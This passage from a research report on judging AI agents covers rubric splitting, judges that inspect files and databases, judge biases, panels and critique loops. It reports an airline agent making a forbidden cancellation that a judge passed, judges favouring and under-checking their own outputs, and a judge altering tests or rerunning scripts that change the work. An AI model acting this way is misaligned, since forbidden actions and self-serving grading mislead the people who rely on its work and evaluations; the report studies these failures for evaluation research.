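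Splitting also has benefits that an error rate doesn't capture. An evaluator can see which criterion an agent failed and correct a single wrong verdict. In Sunkavalli's essay study, separate calls reduced the influence of a judge's general impression.

Starace and colleagues expect that better judges will need less splitting. In one experiment, they merged everything below the third level of a PaperBench tree and had the judge give each merged branch a score between 0 and 1. Grading cost a tenth as much, and the total score hardly changed. But they tested this on a single attempt, and they mention that it worked badly in other cases. RAND's judges are all old now, and none was a reasoning model, so an evaluator with a newer judge should try both splitting and a single prompt on a few dozen outputs that experts have graded. If the two do equally well, the evaluator should use the single prompt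 because it is cheaper.

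## Should a judge inspect the work itself?

An agent's report that it has corrected a company's accounts is weak evidence that the accounts are now correct, so a judge that reads only the report can reach the wrong verdict even with a good rubric. An agentic judge gathers its own evidence, for example by opening files, querying a database or running code. This often makes its verdicts more accurate, but it takes time and introduces new sources of error.

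### A consistent judge that was often wrong

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied judges that read transcripts. The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up or change records in a database. Im ran 2,160 episodes, each a complete conversation about one request, on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. Four evaluators then scored every episode:

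- **State check:** a program compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones for that task.
- **Judge:** GPT-4.1 mini reads the conversation, including the agent's tool calls and their results, and passes or fails it.
- **Judge with policy:** the same model also receives the company's policy document.
- **Write rule:** a program looks at whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change happened. It fails the episode if only one of these is true.

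In one episode, a customer asked the airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy didn't allow it, but the agent cancelled anyway. The conversation ended smoothly and politely, and the judge passed the episode. The state check and the write rule both failed it.

The judge graded each episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the state check on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the state check had failed, and failed 17 that the state check had passed. Since the judge passed about 96% of all episodes, chance would produce 53% agreement, so kappa is about 0.07.

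A judge can therefore be consistent without being correct. For example, a judge that passed every episode without reading it would be perfectly consistent. Repeating the grading can reveal that a judge is too erratic to use, but it can't show that a consistent judge's grades are correct.

The state check can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes by hand without seeing any automatic verdicts. They judged whether the agent in each episode had handled the request correctly, followed the policy and made the right decision about changing the database. They confirmed 11 forbidden writes, in which the agent changed the database when it shouldn't have. Im also had two larger models judge the same episodes. The agreement figures below are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

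| Evaluator | Agreement with people on whether the request was handled correctly | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
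| Write rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| State check | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

The judges in this table read full transcripts. In the main experiment, where a program shortened long transcripts, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 forbidden writes both with and without the policy.

The transcript included the tool call that cancelled the reservation, so missing evidence doesn't explain these false passes well. The judge also had to recognise that the cancellation was wrong, and the policy document didn't help the two smaller models do so. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write but marked most of the fully correct episodes as failures. Perhaps it counted missteps that the agent had corrected by the end, while the human graders excused them. People also found policy compliance hard to judge. The two graders' kappa was only 0.31, even after they had discussed the criterion and graded again.

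The write rule has a perfect record by definition, because Im counted a write as forbidden only if the benchmark expected no write, and the rule fails all such writes. The rule doesn't check whether an expected change was the right one, so an agent that cancels the wrong reservation can pass. In 53 of the labelled episodes, people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule missed 29 of these, including 25 in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. But the rule costs almost nothing to run, and it catches a serious failure that most of the judges missed. A company that can specify in advance which requests should lead to a change could use the rule alongside a judge.

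The study tested older agents on two kinds of customer service, with judges from a single company. Its eleven forbidden writes are also too few to estimate rates precisely. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of them, which is compatible with a true pass rate from about a quarter to four fifths. None of the judges could query the database, so the study doesn't show how an agentic judge would have done.

### Choose, observe, update, decide

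You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, give a formal definition of the difference. An ordinary model judge turns the output *x* and the supplied context *C*, such as a rubric or a reference, directly into a verdict *ŷ*:

ŷ = J(x, C)

An agentic judge instead repeats a loop before it decides:

| Step | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a check | a_t ~ π(· \| s_t) | The judge's strategy π selects an action a_t, given what the judge knows so far, s_t |
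| Observe the result | o_t = Ω(a_t) | The action returns an observation o_t, such as the contents of a file |
| Update | s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t) | The judge adds the result to what it knows |
| Decide | ŷ = g(s_T) | When the checks end, at step T, the judge gives a verdict based on everything it has found |

Suppose an agent enters the telephone lease in Abigail's accounting software and reports an expense of $7,875 and an accrual of $4,875 for 2023. At the start, the judge has only the task, the rubric and this report (s_0). It opens the expense account (a_0), finds $7,875 (o_0) and records that the expense is correct (s_1). It then looks for the accrual and finds that the agent dated it January 2024, so it is missing from the 2023 accounts. The judge fails the output, which it would have passed if it had read only the report.

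The judge can work through a fixed list of checks or choose each check based on what it has found so far. The number of checks can also be set in advance or left to the judge.

You et al. use "agentic" for judges that gather evidence and also for groups of judges that reassess a verdict after reading each other's reasons, though not for judges that only repeat the same grading and vote. Some of the "agentic" judges in their comparison therefore never inspect anything outside the text.

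### Evidence from software projects

For the original experiment, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (*Agent-as-a-Judge*, 2024) created DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving a chart in a particular folder. Three agent systems running on GPT-4o attempted every task. Three experts then checked each requirement separately and argued over their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which took them 86.5 hours altogether.

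The agentic judge mapped the project's files, found and read the ones relevant to a requirement, and decided whether the agent had met it. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the experts' consensus when it had the files but no transcript. The figures in brackets are kappas implied by the published pass rates.

| System judged | Plain model judge | Agentic judge | Average single expert |
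|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2% (0.52) | 88.5% (0.68) | 89.3% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3% (0.25) | 83.9% (0.68) | 84.9% |
| OpenHands | 60.4% (0.11) | 90.4% (0.80) | 85.7% |

On OpenHands, the plain judge did little better than chance. It marked 11% of the requirements as met, while the experts marked 43%. Adding transcripts raised the plain judge's agreement with the experts to 70.8%, still about 20 points below the agentic judge's.

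The agentic judge did about as well as a single expert, even though the comparison favours the experts, who had helped to form the consensus. But one of the three experts made many more errors than the others, which lowered their average. A majority vote of the three matched the consensus on 94% to 95% of requirements, more than the agentic judge did.

Adding components to the judge didn't always improve it. On OpenHands, a judge that could only check whether a requirement was met agreed with the experts 65.0% of the time. Adding a map of the project raised agreement to 76.0%, letting the judge read files raised it to 82.2%, and letting it locate the relevant ones raised it to 90.4%. But a memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one wrong verdict could lead to others, and a module for planning its next steps proved unstable.

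*Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more structured approach. Its benchmark, PRDBench, has 50 Python projects and 1,258 criteria. Each criterion comes with commands to run and the expected result, so the judge mostly has to run the test and interpret what happens. The judge scores each criterion 2 for a pass, 1 if the program runs but produces the wrong result, and 0 if it doesn't run.

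Fu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 911 evaluations whose scores matched those given by people. On projects by agents that weren't in its training data, it matched the human score for 92.7% of the criteria. Without this training, the same model matched only 55.5% with the same tools, so access to evidence isn't enough if the judge can't use it well. Special training isn't always necessary, though, since three other general-purpose models reached 87% to 88%.

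### Fewer false fails, but many false passes

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agentic judges on a wider range of work: web research, files, databases and office documents. It has 155 tasks and 516 agent attempts that people or checked scripts had labelled. For files, databases and documents, Shi and colleagues replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, then let the judge explore it.

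Tools raised the average F1 of DeepSeek V3.2 from 64.5% to 77.3% and that of GPT-5 mini from 59.0% to 72.4%. Only DeepSeek did better than the best judges without tools, although Shi and colleagues report that both models did. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% without tools, which is higher than GPT-5 mini's score with them.

F1 also hides an important difference between the two kinds of error. These are DeepSeek's error rates on five of the seven types of task:

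| Work judged | False passes, no tools | False passes, tools | False fails, no tools | False fails, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research with several steps | 20.6% | 36.1% | 49.3% | 17.4% |
| Files | 49.8% | 49.3% | 30.5% | 8.6% |
| Databases | 69.8% | 56.6% | 11.4% | 6.4% |
| Slides | 11.1% | 11.1% | 54.0% | 20.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 33.3% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 21.1% |

Most of DeepSeek's improvement came from accepting good work it had previously rejected. It still passed about half of the bad outputs, even after looking at the files. GPT-5 mini had fewer false passes on six of the seven types of task, but it passed 38% of the bad outputs involving files. An agentic judge may therefore not be enough for an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid false passes.

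Tools can also make a judge worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on the file tasks fell from 69.8% to 62.7% when it could inspect the files, although it improved on the other two task types.

### When there is little to inspect

You et al. compared five agentic judges with three ordinary judges trained to reason. They used three benchmarks in which a judge has to identify the better of two responses. One agentic judge, TIR-Judge, was trained to write and run code. The table gives its accuracy and the range for the others.

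| Benchmark | TIR-Judge | Other four agentic judges | Three ordinary judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1% | 52.0–87.6% | 80.1–86.0% |
| RM-Bench | 83.7% | 50.2–66.9% | 70.4–73.9% |
| JudgeBench | 66.7% | 44.8–51.9% | 64.6–67.7% |

TIR-Judge did best on two benchmarks, but two of the ordinary judges narrowly beat it on JudgeBench. The other agentic judges scored below all three ordinary ones on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench, so an agentic design doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

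The comparison is weaker evidence about whether inspection itself helps, because the judges differ in model and training as well as design. The benchmarks also contain only finished text responses, with no changed database or folder of files to examine. You et al. acknowledge that such benchmarks only partly capture the benefits of seeking evidence. Their results are therefore compatible with those of AJ-Bench, where the same model judged the same work with and without tools.

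Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, made a similar comparison on pairs of text responses. They added web search and code execution to several judges, and the effect depended on the task:

- **Difficult code:** a GPT-4o judge with a detailed prompt chose the correct program 38% of the time without tools and 72% with them. The result without tools is worse than guessing, possibly because GPT-4 wrote the incorrect programs and the judges preferred its style.
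- **Long factual answers:** tools raised a GPT-4o judge's accuracy from 63% to 81% with a simple prompt, but only from 78% to 80% with the detailed prompt. Better instructions achieved most of the same improvement without tools.
- **Hard arithmetic problems:** the GPT-4o judge with the detailed prompt did better without tools than any of the judges with them.
- **Simple code:** judges that were already right more than 97% of the time lost up to 9 percentage points.

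These judges are old, but the pattern makes sense. Running a program can show whether it works when reading the code isn't enough. If the judge can already see the answer, an extra step mainly adds another chance for error.

### Costs and new errors

In the DevAI experiment, the agentic judge took 118 minutes and cost $30.58. The plain judge took 11 minutes but cost almost as much, $29.63, because it couldn't select the relevant text. Zhuge and colleagues put the experts' cost at $1,297.50, assuming $15 an hour, which is far less than most experts would charge. Larger benchmarks can take much longer to judge. Fu and colleagues' judge takes 108 seconds per criterion on average, so checking all 1,258 criteria one after another would take about 38 hours for each agent tested.

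#### Wrong or misread evidence

An agentic judge can check the wrong part of the work. In one AJ-Bench task, an agent had to find a bug in a code file, where one layer of a neural network expected the wrong number of inputs. The agent changed something unrelated. The judge read the whole file and analysed the agent's change at length, but never checked the faulty layer.

More often, the judge finds the right evidence and misuses it. When Shi and colleagues analysed DeepSeek's errors on the file tasks, they attributed 56% to misreading a tool's result, 37% to faulty reasoning from correct evidence, and about 7% to using the wrong tool or not using one. In one of these tasks, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge found all seven pairs of duplicates and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but passed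 the output because it thought the agent's interpretation was "defensible".

The software around a judge can also remove evidence before the judge sees it. Im tested a model that reviewed database changes before they took effect. In one retail episode, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status was at character 950 of a tool result, and the software had cut off everything after character 800.

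#### Stopping too early

A judge can fail an output as soon as it finds one serious fault, but it has to check every requirement before it can safely pass the output. Stopping early therefore tends to cause false passes. In another AJ-Bench task, the agent had to list every date in 2024 mentioned in a set of files. The judge first opened three files from the agent's list and confirmed that they contained 2024 dates. This check can catch invented entries but not missing ones.

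Shi and colleagues found that DeepSeek's F1 rose when they allowed it more steps, especially when the limit had been low. In one case, a judge found that a required file didn't exist and reasoned that the agent had failed, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge reached its token limit or that the software extracted the wrong verdict. Recording an unfinished check as "undecided" would prevent some of these errors.

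#### Changing the work

You et al. warn that a judge with access to live systems can cause unintended side effects. Suppose an agent writes a script that adds the lease expense to Abigail's accounts. If the judge reruns the script to check it, the accounts will show $15,750 instead of $7,875. The judge might then fail a correct output because of its own mistake, and the company would be left with a wrong figure.

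The simplest protection is to give the judge a separate copy of the work, with read-only access wherever it doesn't need to run anything. AJ-Bench creates a separate environment for each attempt on the file, database and document tasks, so a judge's changes can't affect other evaluations. But the judge can still change its own copy, so it should get a fresh one before any check that depends on the original state.

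A judge can also distort the result by changing the test. When Fu and colleagues let agents organise their projects freely, the judge had to rewrite the tests to fit each project. The differences between the agents' scores shrank, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a failed test was the agent's fault or the judge's. They still recommend fixed interfaces, so that the judge can run the same tests on every project.

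## What sways a model judge besides quality?

Even a judge with all the evidence it needs can favour an output for reasons unrelated to quality. The 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench described judges favouring answers because of their position in the prompt, because of their length, and because the judge had written them. Later research found that style and formatting also sway judges. Some of these effects have largely disappeared in newer judges, but others remain.

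### The order of the outputs

Researchers measure the effect of order by showing a judge two outputs, then swapping them and asking again. Some verdicts also change when a judge simply receives the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtracted these random changes:

order effect = share of verdicts that change after a swap − share that change after a repetition

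The effect was at most 6 verdicts per 100 in five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was larger in two older judges, at 37 per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 per 100 for GPT-4o.

Other recent judges do worse, especially on summaries, which are often close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's, though these figures include random changes. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that when order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict, it chose the second summary 87% of the time.

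Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, can differ even between related models. *Reliability without Validity* reports a bias of only 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Evaluators therefore have to test the exact model they use.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the outputs doesn't reliably work. Lukassen and colleagues did this in their prompt, but swapping the order still changed up to 24 in 100 verdicts from typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing text. It is safer to ask in both orders and record a tie unless the same output wins twice. This doubles the number of judge calls, and a judge that is very sensitive to order will produce many ties.

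*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria in a rubric prompt can affect the scores, even when the judge grades one output at a time.

### Length

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models each answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. But a longer answer may deserve its better rank because it covers more, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of length.

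Experiments can test a judge by adding words without adding information. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some statements. In the lease answer, such a clause might be "in line with well-established accounting practice". Several judges, including Llama, Qwen and Gemini models, rewarded these clauses, though judges penalised obvious filler. Lukassen and colleagues also found that padding the better answer turned all five of their 2026 judges against it in some cases, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding.

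Most judges can still recognise useful detail. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the judges preferred a complete answer to a cut-off version of it 88% to 100% of the time.

An evaluator can estimate how much a judge rewards empty elaboration and statistically correct the judge's scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that this correction helped biased judges identify the best items. But Claude Haiku, which had little of this bias, found 93% of the best items before the correction and 87% after it. The evaluator should therefore measure the bias before correcting for it.

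### Style and formatting

Lukassen and colleagues tested how judges respond to style, using answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The 2026 judges were no less sensitive to tone than the older ones, and the typed decision models were very sensitive to it. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

Some of these changed verdicts may be reasonable. Both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so rewriting it in an angry or fearful tone could remove that advantage. The judges also marked down answers with invented citations, which may be sensible.

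Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which rich formatting swayed both human and model judges. Their own later tests varied tone and citations but not headings, lists or layout, so the effect of formatting on newer judges is less clear.

Formatting can also be part of the job. GDPval's experts rated Claude Opus 4.1 highly, in part for its slide layouts and document formatting. An evaluator can give presentation its own criterion and a fixed weight, then judge accuracy in a separate call, so an attractive layout has less influence on the accuracy score.

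An output can also contain text aimed at the judge.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs more favourably than their quality warrants. It can extend to the outputs of related models, such as those from the same developer.

A model judge's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may in fact be better. If a model chooses its own answer in 80% of comparisons, it may be biased, or its answers may be better 80% of the time. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the two explanations.

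#### The same answer, different judges

Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. They hid the models' names, shuffled the answers and calculated:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

Self-preference is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. For example, if a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, its self-preference is two places. The average self-preference was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers.

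| Judge | Average rank of its answers (1 is best) | Self-preference, in places | Competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
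| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column is misleading on its own. The Qwen models usually ranked their own answers below the competition, but still higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges gave them an average rank of about 2.0. Claude could therefore raise them by only about one place, so its 0.97 is close to the maximum and can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.94.

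The other judges are also an imperfect standard. A model that favors brevity more than they do may write short answers and rank all short answers highly, including its competitors'. The doctors' review that could show which judges were right is still incomplete.

#### Equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders, and Yang and colleagues calculated:

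self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times − share in which it chose a preselected answer by another model both times

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs. In pairs that didn't include its own answer, it chose the preselected answer both times in 43.4%. The difference, 0.307, was the highest self-preference of the 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, which means it tended to choose other models' answers over its own. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias.

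Greater ability to recognise the better answer did not reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues also gave the models pairs in which one answer was much better. Thirteen models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six had a substantial bias towards their own answers, four had one against them, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the best at recognising the better answer and also had the strongest self-preference.

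The measure has two weaknesses. First, the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling answers equal. In a check on difficult cases, human experts agreed with the automatic classification 79.8% of the time. Second, subtracting the second share can't completely remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that favors short answers and also writes them will still choose its own unusually often.

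#### Equally bad answers

A judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's. They measured how likely the judge was to choose its own answer, then replaced that answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one and measured how likely the judge was to choose the replacement.

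On average, judges' uncertainty about hard questions explained all but 10.4% of the self-preference found by earlier methods. But even after accounting for this uncertainty, Qwen 2.5 72B was 20 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Most of these judges are old, so the 10.4% may not apply to newer ones.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check. In one experiment, models wrote code and judges decided which tests it would pass. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, but when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to miss the failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's. When cases were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups,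 and zero in the fourth.

When a model judge scores its own work too high, the cause may be a misunderstanding of the task more than a preference for its own output. A model that writes a bug because it misunderstands the task will probably misjudge the code for the same reason. On simple instructions such as "use no commas", only two of 12 judges clearly overrated their own work.

On HealthBench's medical criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after adjustment for its general leniency. That margin could change the ranking of the leading models.

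#### Recognition or familiar style?

Model judges can favour their own work even when the models' names are hidden. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 questions with the names visible, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A judge may prefer writing that resembles its own.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on work without a writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then rated the selections from 1 to 7. When the selections were unlabelled, the models' preference for their own disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and the judges' severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

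Selections marked "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those marked "another language model" about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship therefore removes this effect, but it doesn't hide the writing style. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from GDPval's files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person.

#### When developers use their own judges

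GDPval's GPT-5 grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Self-preference could explain this, but that work is also harder to tell apart from an expert's, which would lower agreement no matter who developed the grader.

A judge may also favor models related to it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges that read images, found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. An evaluator should therefore choose a judge unrelated to the agents being compared. GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded its own work in PaperBenchX, had the largest self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' study.

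If no unrelated judge is good enough, the evaluator can ask the judge which output is better on each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and count how many each output wins. Yang and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help, and neither did a general rubric. In Ansari and colleagues' study, self-preference was 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one.

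### Panels of different judges

A majority vote among several judges can override one judge's bias towards its own work. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

A panel can correct an error only if most of its members don't make the same one. Suppose each judge gives the wrong verdict on 20 of 100 outputs. The table shows how many wrong verdicts a majority vote would leave on average.

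| Judges' errors | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 20 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Half shared | 20 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| All shared | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the middle row, all the judges are wrong about the same ten outputs, perhaps because of the outputs' tone, and make their other errors independently. Adding judges can remove nearly all the independent errors but none of the ten shared ones.

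Real judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the standard. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth from the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, φ:

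effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

Repeated votes by one model add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels of copies of the same Qwen3 judge.

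Self-preference differs between judges, so a panel is better at reducing it than at reducing effects the judges share. Tone seems to be one of these shared effects, because Lukassen and colleagues found that some emotional rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none.

The best single judge in Kohli's study was right 71.8% of the time, about as often as the panel, and on two similar datasets the best judge clearly beat the panel. But an evaluator needs outputs with known verdicts to find the best judge. Without them, a panel is still a reasonable choice if the evaluator can afford the extra calls, because the average judge was right only 67.5% of the time.

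## Do rounds of criticism improve the work or only the score?

Most of the judges described so far only gave a verdict. In a critique loop, the agent attempts the task, a reviewer lists faults, the agent revises, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. Sometimes the reviewer is the agent's own model with a different prompt.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) traces the method to two systems from 2023. In Self-Refine, one model writes an answer, comments on it and revises it. In Reflexion, an agent writes notes on what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads them before trying again. Both rely on the model's ability to judge its own work. Huang and colleagues objected in 2023 that models often lack this ability. Without outside feedback, the models they tested didn't get better at reasoning tasks by correcting themselves, and sometimes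 got worse.

A higher score after five rounds may mean that the comments helped. It may also mean only that the agent had five tries, or that the output now suits this judge better.

### Feedback or just another try?

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the improvement comes from extra tries. The study used 13 open-weight models and four sets of problems: olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), puzzles about the rules of unfamiliar languages (BBEH Linguini) and grid puzzles (ARC-AGI1). One model, the student, attempted a problem. If an automatic checker rejected the answer, a second model, the teacher, explained the mistake. In the main experiments, the teacher did not see the solution. The student had up to ten attempts. Every model took both roles, which gave 169 student-teacher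 pairs.

They calculated accuracy after K attempts and the gain over the first attempt:

acc@K = share of problems solved within K attempts

gain@K = acc@K − acc@1

A student that solves 24% of the problems at once and 60% within ten attempts has a gain of 36 percentage points.

In a retry-only control, the student received no comments, only an instruction to revise and correct its solution. In another condition, the student's own model acted as the teacher. The table shows the average gain after ten attempts, in percentage points.

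| Problems | Retrying only | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| BBEH Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

On Omni-MATH, students gained an average of 24.7 points with self-criticism and 20.7 from retrying alone. Without the retry control, a developer might credit self-criticism with the full 24.7 points. The gains also varied widely between students. Six of the 13 gained less from their own feedback than from retrying, while Qwen3.5-9B gained 53.1 points with its own feedback and 24.6 from retrying.

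The last column is somewhat inflated, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. Luck can't explain most of the improvement, though, since the same model, Gemma 4 26B, was the best teacher for ten of the 13 students on Omni-MATH. The average gain on that benchmark across all teachers was 28.3 points.

The ARC-AGI1 row is less reliable. Gemma 4 31B solved 10.5% of the puzzles on its first attempt in the retry-only runs, but 53.3% in the runs where it gave itself feedback. No feedback had been given before the first attempt in either case, so something else must have differed between the runs.

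The first five of the ten attempts produced 71% to 87% of the total improvement, depending on the problems. The second attempt alone produced 31% to 58%.

The choice of student also mattered much more than the choice of teacher. A comment can point to the mistake, but the student still has to work out a correct solution. The choice of student explained 80% to 96% of the variation in gain between student-teacher pairs, and the choice of teacher explained 1% to 13%. On the language puzzles, GPT-OSS-120B went from 13.7% solved to 25.4%, while Gemma 4 31B went from 9.5% to 36.8%.

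For any one student, final accuracy was still 9 to 16 points higher with the best teacher than with the worst. A teacher's own skill at solving the problems did not reliably predict how much it helped. When Cupiał and colleagues compared two teachers of the same student, the weaker solver helped more in 30% to 41% of cases.

### Loops without a checker

In these experiments, the checker ended the loop as soon as an answer was correct, so a student could not spoil it and accuracy could not fall. Even the retry-only control gave the student useful information, because a request to revise meant that its last answer was wrong. An agent writing a market report has neither advantage, so developers shouldn't expect gains of the same size on such work. They still need a retry-only control, because extra attempts can change an output even without criticism.

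Kumar and colleagues came closer to this situation because they used a checker only to measure the result, not to stop the loop. They tested 1,080 responses to instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a required format. The responses initially met 84% of the constraints. When the model was free to revise without comments, it fixed 98 violations and introduced 56, which raised the figure to 87%.

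Comments from a judge that saw the response but not the instructions reduced the figure to 70%. The model fixed about as many constraints as before (90) but broke 331. In 185 of these cases, the judge had complained about a constraint that the response already met. The other 146 were side effects of edits made for other reasons. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell with each round, from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68%.

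In practice, a judge can lack some of the instructions because it sees a user's request but not the developer's separate requirements. Kumar and colleagues simulated this by removing the constraints from the request that the judge saw, and its comments lowered the share by 8 points. Comments from a judge with the full instructions raised it by about 4 points on the full set, only slightly more than revision without comments.

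Asking a model to revise without giving it feedback can make its work worse. On school-level arithmetic problems, a model told only to revise spoiled 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check a word limit, but has nothing more to consult after finishing a calculation, so a request to revise mainly pushes it to change its answer. Good comments can overcome this. With the problem in view, feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised accuracy by about 6 points, while feedback from a Gemini judge lowered it by 2, a drop small enough to be chance.

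Retrying also explains much of the change in more creative work. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, asked GPT-4o to propose follow-ups to 150 research papers and revise each proposal twice. The first proposals stayed too close to the original papers, compared with papers that later cited them. Aguilar Martín measured closeness by cosine similarity, a score for how alike two texts are in meaning, and recorded how far it fell:

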